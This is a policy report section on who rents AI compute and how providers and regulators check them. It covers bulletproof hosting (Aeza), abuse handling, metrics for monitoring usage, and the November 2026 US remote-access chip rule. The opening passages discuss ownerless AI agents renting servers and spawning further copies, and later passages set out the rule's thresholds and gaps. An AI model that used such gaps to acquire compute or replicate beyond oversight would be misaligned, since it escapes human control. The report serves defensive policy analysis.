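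A compute provider can't rely on a public registry to identify who is responsible for an AI agent. ERC-8004, a system on the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents register an identity and collect feedback from those they have dealt with. Gong reports research finding that many entries are placeholders with no active agent, so a provider that relied on the registry would learn only that an entry exists. As with any identity check, the named person may also have lent or sold their identity.

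### When the seller has no duty to ask

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required ownership details from foreign customers. An agent with no owner could not have given them truthfully, so the provider would have had a reason to refuse it. Without such a rule, a provider can accept the payment and start the server. US sanctions still apply, but a provider can't check a customer against the sanctions list without a name.

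Providers have little commercial reason to turn away an AI agent that pays in advance, and the agent could probably still rent a single server under the usual limits on new accounts.

Qu and colleagues suggest measures that don't require knowing a customer's name. Providers could watch for unusual patterns of automated server orders, such as a rented server that keeps renting others. They could also add a small cost or a test for human presence where software signs up with no person involved. Both measures would lower the rate at which new agents spawn, but also annoy honest companies, which routinely automate their server orders. A provider could reduce the annoyance by exempting accounts with a verified owner, which would also give customers a reason to identify themselves voluntarily.

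The law can also target an agent's funds and the people behind it. Courts and regulators currently hold developers and operators responsible for what their software does. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. They discuss giving agents a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance, but they worry that people would use this to avoid liability themselves. They prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping anyone who helped launch it or profits from it liable.

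Even an AI agent that later runs on its own needed someone to write or install it, put the first funds in its wallet and rent its first server. The first rental is a good place to look for the names of the people behind it, but a provider with no duty to ask for a name may never have recorded one.

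## Aeza Group and the large clouds: how providers handle abuse

A provider that doesn't know a customer's name can still shut down the customer's server when someone complains about it. Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, allegedly sold bulletproof hosting, in which the host rents out servers and promises to ignore legal requests and abuse reports (complaints that a customer is using the servers to do harm).

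### What Aeza sold

The US sanctioned Aeza on July 1, 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists its alleged customers. They include the people behind Meduza and Lumma, two infostealers (programs that copy passwords and other credentials from infected computers), who used Aeza's servers against US defence and technology companies. Aeza also hosted a ransomware group and BlackSprut, a Russian darknet drug market. Aeza's British branch leased internet addresses to criminals.

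The announcement doesn't mention accelerators, and Aeza's known customers had little need for them. The connection to illicit compute is indirect, through infostealers that collect the kind of logins and keys thieves use to get into other people's cloud accounts.

Aeza took at least some of its money in cryptocurrency. Its sanctions entry from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, lists an address on the Tron blockchain. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025) reports that this address received over $350,000. The address's owner regularly cashed out at exchanges and payment companies, and intermediate addresses connected it to Garantex. The total is modest for a hosting company, enough to pay for an eight-H100 server for about two years, but one address probably doesn't show all of Aeza's income.

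Aeza rejects the allegations. Its co-founder Arseny Penzev told journalists that when the Russian internet censor complains about a customer, Aeza forwards the complaint to that customer. "That is where our mission ends," he said. He said the company handled every abuse report the same way (Vejnbender, 2025, *From Darknet to Disinfo*). He also said BlackSprut had been the customer of a reseller, and that Aeza dropped the reseller after receiving many reports about it.

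Ordinary hosts also forward complaints, because the customer may be an honest company whose server somebody has hacked. But if the customer is the criminal, forwarding only warns them, so the important test is whether the host switches the server off if the abuse continues. The reseller explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Treasury's claim that Aeza's technical director oversaw putting BlackSprut on its machines. Russian authorities arrested Penzev and another co-founder over BlackSprut in April 2025.

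### Carrying on under new names

A hosting company can keep most of its business under a new name if it keeps its internet addresses. Hosts hold these addresses in blocks, and a regional registry records which company has each block. The host announces its blocks to the rest of the internet under a network number. Reassigning a block to a new company changes the name in the registry's records, but the servers can stay where they are and customers may hardly notice.

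The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) found in registry records that Aeza started doing this almost immediately. On the evening of July 1, a few hours after the sanctions, somebody registered a Serbian company, Smart Digital Ideas, with the registry, and Aeza began moving addresses to it within a day. Two days later a British company, Hypercore, appeared and also started receiving addresses. On July 20 the security company Silent Push detected blocks moving from Aeza's main network to a new one that Hypercore had obtained ten days earlier and that already held more than 2,100 addresses.

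The US and UK sanctioned Hypercore on November 19, 2025, and the UK sanctioned Aeza Group the same day. Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025) reports that the US also sanctioned Aeza's new director and a man it accused of setting up companies and payment methods to keep Aeza running. Cybersecurity Dive reports sanctions on sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

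The governments took about twenty weeks to sanction each replacement, which Aeza had set up in a day or two. Recorded Future (2026) saw malicious activity on Aeza's networks rise in the month after the November sanctions. By February 2026, Hypercore's blocks were moving to NetCrafters, an Estonian company that Recorded Future believes Aeza also runs.

Like other hosts, Aeza needed a larger network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. DataCamp, a British company, ended its contract with Aeza in 2024 after researchers described Aeza's part in a Russian disinformation campaign. Aeza switched to aurologic, a German company, which in November 2025 was still carrying about half of the address blocks on Aeza's main network. Aurologic's chief executive had argued that Aeza Group was not its contractual customer, that there was little abuse and that his company followed German law. But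 aurologic was connecting Aeza's British branch, which the US had also sanctioned. The EU had not sanctioned Aeza by December 2025, so he may well be right that aurologic followed German law.

Recorded Future found that 70 percent of the most prominent high-risk hosts of 2025 relied on one carrier, aurologic. Pressure on aurologic could therefore achieve more than sanctions on front companies, though it would also cut off any honest customers those hosts had.

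Police seizures seem to work better than sanctions. In November 2025, Dutch police seized thousands of servers from a bulletproof host they didn't name. Recorded Future identifies it as CrazyRDP, which advertised that it didn't check customers' identities or keep logs. Its networks went offline immediately. By contrast, Stark Industries, a host that the EU sanctioned in May 2025, rebranded the same month.

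Operators would lose even more money to seizure if the machines contained accelerators, because eight H100s cost a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas a criminal's control server is cheap and easy to replace. Anyone planning a bulletproof accelerator service would probably prefer to lease the hardware from a respectable provider and leave the risk to that provider.

### What the 2025 guidance asks of ordinary providers

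US and allied cybersecurity agencies published guidance on this kind of leasing on the same day as the Hypercore sanctions. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partners, defines a bulletproof host as one that "knowingly and intentionally" leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals, which excludes a company that is merely slow to handle abuse reports. The agencies write that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity they have leased or stolen from legitimate hosts and clouds, which may not know this is happening.

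The agencies advise caution about blocking all traffic from a bad host's network. These hosts spread themselves thinly over many networks, so blocking a whole network also cuts off honest customers. A host can also get a new network number within two to five business days. The agencies instead recommend keeping lists of specific malicious addresses, reviewing them regularly, and giving people a quick way to complain if they are wrongly listed.

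For internet service providers, the agencies also recommend know-your-customer checks before leasing anything to a new customer. The provider might collect:

- personal details and authenticated proof of identity
- bank details, tested for instance with a one-cent payment
- company details, including a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company in financial transactions

Many services send new customers a code, as AWS does at sign-up, but fraudsters often use phone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them. The agencies therefore also suggest that the customer send a code to the provider.

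The one-cent payment also costs almost nothing and shows that the customer controls a real bank account, so the provider can rely on whatever checks the bank did. These measures might not have stopped Hypercore, a properly registered British company. A supplier would have done better to ask why a company a few days old had IP address blocks that recently belonged to a sanctioned host. The guidance also doesn't mention beneficial owners, and providers are free to ignore it because it is not legally binding.

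CISA and its partners also suggest that service providers could agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts with each other. Providers could then block a network's malicious addresses for a set time, such as 90 days, ask its operator to confirm that the abusive customers are gone, and repeat the block if the operator does nothing. This would penalize carriers that tolerate bad customers, and might have affected aurologic. But it depends on competitors agreeing to enforce the code, and a carrier that refuses can take on the customers everyone else has dropped.

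The agencies hope to push criminals from bulletproof hosts to legitimate providers that respond to complaints. If they succeed, the large clouds' abuse desks will have more work. AWS contributed to the guidance.

### What cooperation looks like in practice

Suppose a hospital's security staff trace an attack to a server hosted by a large cloud provider. They send the provider the server's address, the exact time of the attack and an extract from their logs. The time matters because the address may belong to a different customer an hour later. The provider looks up which account held the address at that time and assesses how serious the complaint is, either manually or with software. It usually contacts the customer and sets a deadline for fixing the problem, but it may shut down an attack in progress immediately.

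Six providers handle new customers and complaints in broadly similar ways. The table shows their general practice for small customers. Large customers often negotiate their own terms.

| Provider | Accelerators on a new account | Usual payment | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Quota starts at zero for its most powerful GPU instances | Card, or bank debit in some countries | Customer normally has 24 hours to reply before a possible suspension |
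| Microsoft Azure | Often zero, and free-trial users can't ask for more | Card, or invoice once approved | Security staff investigate and may suspend the subscription |
| Google Cloud | None on a free trial; paying customers request a quota | Card or bank account, or invoice once approved | May suspend the project, and the customer can appeal |
| Hetzner | Rents whole GPU servers; may ask for identity documents | Card, PayPal, direct debit or bank transfer | Forwards the complaint, typically asks for a statement within 24 hours, and may block the server |
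| OVHcloud | Project quota that rises with payment history or on request | Card, PayPal or direct debit | Passes the complaint on and may suspend the service |
| DigitalOcean | Account limits that support staff can raise | Card or PayPal | Passes the complaint on and may cut the server off from the network |

The 24-hour deadlines apply to the customer, so a victim can't tell from them how long the provider will take to read the complaint. A day's delay gives the abuser about $480 of compute on a single eight-H100 server, or $60,000 on 1,000 H100s.

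The quotas probably limit accelerator misuse more than the abuse desks do, because a quota of zero does not depend on someone noticing harm and complaining.

After a provider suspends a customer, the provider's records may matter more to investigators than the server. While they seek a court's permission to see those records, US investigators can order the provider to preserve them for 90 days, and can renew the order once. They generally need only a subpoena for a customer's name and payment details, but a warrant for stored data. If the provider is German or French, they usually need help from the authorities there. Investigators cannot use any of these powers to recover logs that the provider has already deleted.

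A large provider can also sue, as Microsoft did against the Storm-2139 group. A host with ten employees is unlikely to spend the money.

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have exempted providers with approved anti-abuse programmes from its identity checks. The exemption would make sense only if someone could measure how well a provider handles abuse, and the available measurements are easy to misread.

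### Counting malicious servers

Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, counts botnet controllers, the servers that send orders to infected computers and collect the data stolen from them. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) found 14,952 in the first half of 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months. DigitalOcean hosted the most new ones, with 1,017. Amazon had 335 and Aeza, a sanctioned Russian host, had 204, so Aeza looks better than Amazon by this measure.

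The trouble is that Amazon is vastly bigger. If two providers vet their customers equally well and one has a hundred times as many, it will have about a hundred times as many criminals. The simplest correction is to divide by the size of the network:

rate = malicious servers ÷ internet addresses × 100,000.

The Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs) April 1,2026* (2026) gives the number of addresses on each large network and how many of them hosted or spread malware between April and June. CAIDA's *AS 210644* lists 88,576 addresses on Aeza's main network. The rates below combine these figures with the Spamhaus counts.

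| Network | New botnet controllers, Jan–June 2026 | Per 100,000 addresses | Malware addresses, April–June 2026 | Per 100,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 1,017 | 33 | 36,271 | 1,162 |
| Amazon | 335 | 0.14 | 14,585 | 6 |
| Hetzner | 260 | 8 | 3,555 | 112 |
| Aeza | 204 | 230 | | |
| Microsoft | 172 | 0.21 | 10,170 | 12 |
| OVHcloud | 155 | 3 | 3,422 | 71 |
| Google | 155 or fewer | 0.24 or less | 39,910 | 61 |

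Adjusting for size reverses the comparison. Aeza's rate of new controllers is about seven times DigitalOcean's and more than 1,600 times Amazon's. Google has the most malware addresses of the seven, but DigitalOcean's rate is 19 times higher than Google's. Aeza's rate is a rough estimate because the company also runs other networks and some of its addresses have moved to front companies.

Recorded Future also says that raw counts of malicious activity mostly produce a list of the biggest networks. Defenders can't act on such a list by blocking AWS. Recorded Future's Threat Density Score instead divides confirmed malicious activity by network size, and the highest-scoring networks are mostly suspected bulletproof hosts.

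Dividing by size makes the rates of very small networks unreliable. In 2025 Recorded Future described Femo IT Solutions, a British-registered host with just 512 addresses. One hacked server there would give it a rate of 195 per 100,000 addresses, close to Aeza's. Spamhaus lists 17 active controllers on Femo's network, which is harder to attribute to chance. A sensible ranking sets a minimum size, as Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity* (2026) does by leaving out networks with fewer than 50,000 addresses or 25 malware records.

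The number of addresses is also a poor measure of the number of customers. Amazon holds more than 240 million addresses, and many may be idle or serve Amazon itself, which would make its abuse rate look lower. DigitalOcean sells many cheap small servers and probably uses its addresses more heavily. At the other extreme, the Cybercrime Information Center lists a website-building company where three addresses accounted for 6,100 malware records. Dividing by the number of active customers would be much better, but the providers don't publish comparable counts.

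The malware figures don't separate criminals from their victims either. Several home internet companies, including Deutsche Telekom, appear near the top of the list, presumably because their customers' devices are infected. Some of the addresses at DigitalOcean will also belong to honest customers whose servers were hacked, and checking those customers' passports would have made no difference.

### Measuring how quickly providers respond

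Spamhaus treats its count of new controllers as a sign of how well a network vets customers. It publishes a separate count of active controllers to show which networks are slow to deal with reports or have more abuse than they can handle. DigitalOcean had 77 active controllers, Amazon 41, Microsoft 25, Google 22 and Hetzner 15. OVHcloud and Aeza were outside the top twenty, so each had 14 or fewer.

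Dividing active controllers by new ones gives a rough idea of what share stay up. The result is 6 percent for Hetzner, 8 percent for DigitalOcean, 12 percent for Amazon, 15 percent for Microsoft and at most 7 percent for Aeza. Taken literally, these figures would mean that Aeza, a sanctioned bulletproof host, removes controllers more effectively than Amazon.

It almost certainly doesn't. The two counts don't follow the same servers, so the percentages are rough. More importantly, a regulator can't tell from the counts why a controller disappeared, and the criminal may have moved it. CISA and its partners say that bulletproof hosts keep changing addresses and network numbers to avoid blocks. A controller that moves from Aeza to one of its front companies may drop out of Aeza's total and be counted in another. A criminal at Amazon has more reason to stay, since people are reluctant to block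 Amazon's addresses.

In an experiment described in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore sent detailed reports about some websites that were distributing malware, brief reports about others and no reports about the rest. The reports went to the parties responsible for the sites, including hosting providers. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13 percent of those with no report. After 16 days, the figures were 62 and 45 percent. Sites with a brief report fared about the same as those with no report.

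So complaints help, but only when they contain enough evidence to act on, and more than a third of the sites were still infected after two weeks. The experiment is old and mostly concerned hacked websites, whose owners generally want them fixed. A customer doing the harm deliberately would be less cooperative.

### Does a clean record carry over to accelerators?

Nobody has published confirmed cases of accelerator abuse broken down by provider, so there's no direct way to check whether the networks with little malware also control their GPUs well. The best available test is the Parks case. His two victims were almost certainly AWS and Microsoft, which have the lowest malware rates in the table, yet they let him run up $3.5 million in unpaid bills. This is weak evidence, because the fraud was in 2021 and the malware figures are from 2026, but it suggests that a provider can have little malware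 on its network and still control its GPUs poorly.

There is a good reason to expect this. An abuse desk works through complaints, and whether anyone complains depends on who gets hurt and what they can see:

- **An attack launched from the server.** The victim sees the server's address and can report it within minutes.
- **A stolen account.** The owner complains, but perhaps only when the bill arrives. METR had no bill, and the theft lasted three weeks.
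- **Scam messages written by a model.** The victim sees a phone number or an email address. The messages probably went out through some other company, so the victim has no way to know which server wrote them.
- **Training by a company that sanctions or export controls bar from the chips.** If it pays on time, nobody outside has anything to complain about.

In the last case, a provider could answer every abuse report within an hour and still never receive one about the customer. Any harm would come later, from the finished model, which may by then be running on different machines in another country.

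A bad record of handling abuse is more informative than a good one. A host that ignores complaints about ransomware is unlikely to ask a customer why it needs 1,000 H100s. Some skills used in handling abuse also help with screening AI customers, such as recognising that a new account belongs to somebody the provider suspended last week. But it would be a mistake to treat low levels of malware from a provider's network as a reason to exempt it from checking the identity of customers who rent its accelerators.

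### What a provider can see without reading data

If no one complains, the provider has to rely on its rental records, the switches that count the data passing between servers, and the meters that record the servers' electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and a small fraction of that when idle, so the power reading shows roughly how heavily a customer is using the chips.

Different kinds of work leave different patterns:

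| | Power use | Traffic between the customer's servers | Traffic with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | High and steady for weeks | Very heavy, in a regular rhythm | Little, apart from loading data |
| Running a model for users | Rises and falls with demand | Usually light | Steady stream of small requests |
| Mining cryptocurrency | High and steady | Almost none | Light, often to known mining services |

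The difference in internal traffic is enormous. Take the 10-billion-parameter model from the section on marketplaces, training on 14 eight-H100 servers. Each server shares about 20 gigabytes of corrections every five seconds, which comes to

20 × 86,400 ÷ 5 ≈ 346,000 gigabytes a day.

Suppose one of these servers instead runs a finished chatbot that writes 20,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 7 gigabytes of text a day, or perhaps 70 with addressing and encryption. Training moves roughly 5,000 times as much data, so a provider could tell the two apart from traffic counters alone. Encryption hides the data's contents but not its volume. Confidential compute doesn't hide a server's electricity use either.

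These patterns can be misleading. A very large model split over several servers produces heavy internal traffic even when it is only answering questions. Scientific simulations can look like training, and newer training methods are harder to recognize because they share corrections less often. A single server is harder to classify than a cluster because the accelerators inside it exchange data without using the provider's network. When a customer buys through a reseller, the cloud provider can see the machines but does not know who the customer is, and the reseller, who does know, may not have access to the usage measurements.

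Some honest customers will object to the monitoring. The timing and size of a training run are commercial secrets, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft build AI models that compete with those of their cloud customers. Providers already collect most of these figures for billing and maintenance, so the main issue is who may see them. It seems reasonable to limit access to the staff who handle fraud and sanctions, and to exclude the people who build the provider's own models.

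A bigger limitation is that the pattern shows what the customer is doing but not whether the customer is allowed to do it. Training a model is legal for nearly everyone, and a barred company's training run uses the same power and moves the same data as a university's. Detecting a training run therefore only gives the provider a reason to ask about the customer.

A made-up example shows why a provider should ask flagged customers for proof of ownership before suspending them. Suppose a provider rents accelerators to 10,000 customers, and ten of them are fronts for barred companies. Its software flags nine of the ten, along with 2 percent of the honest customers, which is about 200. Only 9 of the 209 flagged accounts, or 4 percent, are fronts. Suspending them all would interrupt service to about 200 honest customers. Asking each for proof of ownership would take about 70 hours of staff time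 at the 20 minutes per customer that Commerce assumed, or cost about $940,000 at the top of the banks' price range, and a large cloud could manage either.

Billing records help decide which of the 209 to look at first. A company with twelve employees and no product might be spending $1.8 million a month. The payments might come from an unrelated business, or the people managing the servers might always log in from a country where the customer claims to have no staff. Each can have an innocent explanation. The small company may have a rich investor, for example, and its engineers may work abroad.

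The nine fronts will also have explanations ready, so the provider has to check their answers against sources the customer doesn't control. The bank that sent the money can confirm whose account it came from, and a company register may show that the customer was formed three weeks ago. If the provider only records the answers, the customer can keep using the cluster.

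## Chinese firms renting chips abroad: the November 2026 US rule

A Chinese company can sometimes get access to restricted accelerators without using a front company. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, arranged for computing capacity under its own name, so its supplier could easily identify it. For years US export controls allowed rentals like this, because they restricted shipping chips to China but not letting Chinese customers use chips located elsewhere. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for the larger rentals. Coverage depends mainly on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

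### Why renting was legal

The gap predates the AI boom. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in January 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It repeated this view in 2014.

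The decision mattered much more after October 2022, when the US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

The US position on Chinese subsidiaries that bought chips abroad was less clear. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for Chinese firms outside China, and that Commerce closed it about a year later by issuing guidance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports Commerce's view that the licence requirement for these firms was older than the Diffusion Rule and had applied all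 along. Even if that is legally correct, some sellers may have honestly believed that they didn't need a licence.

The same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had, without defining the term.

### Megaspeed: records and allegations

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, operated in this gap. Reuters obtained 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) puts their total at about $13.3 billion, across contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) gives the same sum in Singapore dollars but describes all of it as contracts for Nvidia hardware. That description is probably too simple, because the records include about $300 million of agreements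 between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, and a customer's deposit may have paid for servers counted elsewhere in the total.

Apex is one of the largest customers in the records. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports $3.6 billion in deposits from the Alibaba unit. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* ("Nvidia chips worth $13.3 billion for customers from China"; 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, describes one entry of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and another of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests racks of 72 accelerators. If so, the smaller entry alone covers almost 32,000 accelerators.

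Both entries amended an existing agreement under which the customer would pay for capacity in overseas data centres instead of buying the hardware. The documents are good evidence of what Megaspeed planned to sell, but as InternetUA notes, they don't identify the end users, confirm that Chinese firms ever connected to the machines, or prove that any hardware went to China.

The official timeline is better established. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments:

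- In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export-control violations.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

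In late November 2026, the US put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist, citing the risk that advanced equipment would reach unauthorised users. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months earlier. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never broke US export rules.

The most serious allegation came in an indictment that prosecutors announced on December 8. It accuses Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company, of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors say he conspired with a co-founder and a former sales manager of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of its servers. The article doesn't say how much of that total involved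 Megaspeed.

The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, while Shao and the former sales manager are fugitives. Another defendant, a former Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did.

The Megaspeed story therefore involves two different activities. Shipping restricted servers to China without a licence was already illegal before the November rule. Renting to Alibaba's subsidiary from a data centre in Malaysia was mostly outside the regulations, according to the government's published opinions. The November rule deals mainly with this kind of rental.

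### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the new controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

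Politics probably affected the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. One of them was Senator Maria Cantwell, who challenged its handling of Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Unusually, the announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the term a recent presidential order uses in place of "artificial intelligence".)

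#### A licence for the chips behind the rental

The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres and does not make renting itself an export. Suppose a Malaysian company orders accelerator servers from a US manufacturer for a new data centre. The manufacturer needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country on the US arms-embargo list. That list has more than 20 countries, including China.

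As in the 2024 identity proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Officials decide each application case by case.

US export rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. If the Malaysian company has no Chinese customers when it buys the servers but takes on a large one a year later, it may need a licence itself. The law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the same applies to an owner who had no part in the original purchase. Building the chip into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the restriction either.

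Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is strong against a company that wants to expand or will soon need newer chips, but much weaker against one that already has all the hardware it wants and plans to run it until it wears out.

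The treatment of older deals may be disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably object if officials now treated its old rentals as violations.

#### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social network puts first. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security.

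The exception covers a lot of ordinary business, but it depends on what the customer does with the machines, which the provider usually can't see. Alibaba, for example, needs recommenders for its online shops and also develops language models, and it can use the same accelerators for both. A provider could notice if a cluster that supposedly served shoppers ran at full power day and night for six weeks. But companies also train recommenders, and that would be difficult to distinguish from other training without looking at the software.

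#### The five added countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. A US cloud company building in Malaysia could use this exemption, but it would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

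This part bears most directly on smuggling, because officials can examine a sale before the servers leave. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and its records mention projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so four of the five countries match its business. However, Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't name Megaspeed, and criticises BIS for not publishing evidence about each country. The criticism seems fair, particularly for Brazil, since a busy technology trade doesn't show that a government tolerates smuggling.

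### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

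The threshold therefore allows about 758 H100s. The newer H200 has more memory but the same computing speed, which is consistent with a January 2026 rule that gives the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

| Accelerator | Approximate TPP | Number at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 (each accelerator) | 60,000 | 200 |

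The figures for the newer chips also come from Nvidia's specifications. A GB300 rack holds 72 accelerators, so two racks stay below the threshold and three exceed it. If Apex's 440 systems were racks of 72 B200-class chips, they would total nearly 100 times the threshold.

The measure is somewhat uneven across chips. The GB300's high TPP comes from its speed at four-bit arithmetic, which is useful for running models. Developers usually train at higher precision, where 200 GB300s perform about a third less computation than 758 H100s. A Chinese customer that wants to train as much as possible without triggering the rule would do better with H100s.

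At the speed used earlier in the report, 758 H100s perform about 8 × 10^23 operations a month and cost $1.4 million at $2.50 an hour. They would need about 26 months to reach the outside estimate for GPT-4. That sounds reassuring, but a company can train a good model with much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections. On 758 chips that is

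2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours, or five months.

This leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but a Chinese firm could still repeat the main training run of a widely used model without reaching the threshold.

Running models takes less compute than training them. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter fits on one server with eight H100s, so the allowance is enough for about 94 copies. That could support a sizeable business or a large number of AI agents. The threshold mainly limits frontier training, where the largest clusters have 100,000 accelerators or more, and does little to restrict the use of finished models.

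#### Adding up linked data centres

The threshold applies across "linked data centres", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and running them together. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

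It is less clear whether the rule adds together the chips rented by separate customers. Wiley's summary refers to computing power provided to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster's to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, each would be far below the threshold, but their combined 1,000 chips would exceed it. Counting customers separately would let a provider build a large business out of small Chinese customers, while counting them together could make a startup's access depend on what its competitors rent. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be among the main subjects of public comment.

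### Finding the ultimate parent

The rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters, which must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. These checks are closer to those a bank makes, and to those the Commerce Department proposed for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, than to an ordinary cloud sign-up.

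Apex is an easy case because a provider that looked up its shareholders would trace it to Alibaba, which is headquartered in Hangzhou, China. Using headquarters rather than place of registration matters here, because Alibaba's top company is registered in the Cayman Islands and a provider that checked only the registration papers would miss the Chinese headquarters.

Other customers are harder to classify. A startup might move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore while keeping its engineers in China. Chinese investors might own 40 percent of a company whose largest shareholder is Malaysian. Due diligence should reveal these facts, but the licence requirement depends on the headquarters and the ultimate parent, so a provider may learn about substantial Chinese ownership and still conclude that it needs no licence.

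The Megaspeed case shows how difficult it can be to establish who controls a company. Singapore's government says Alice Huang had been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairwoman and one of its key controllers. The Straits Times reports that police found insufficient evidence of offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Chip sellers rely mostly on forms that customers fill in, and cannot compel answers or compare them with seized records as police can.

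The seller has some advantages at this scale. A review at the top of the banks' price range, $4,500, costs about 0.3 percent of one month's rent for 758 H100s. The seller can also ask who is paying. A young company without revenue that offers a $100 million deposit must have got the money from somebody, and its bank can help establish who, though these checks won't expose every front company.

The rule also covers indirect access, so a cloud provider whose customers resell capacity would have to keep checking who uses it for as long as the contract lasts.

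### How sellers may respond

Chip sellers have reportedly begun refusing to sell to cloud providers that serve Chinese firms, and Nvidia has reportedly set a quota for non-Chinese customers at the cloud providers it supplies. It is too early to say how widespread either practice is.

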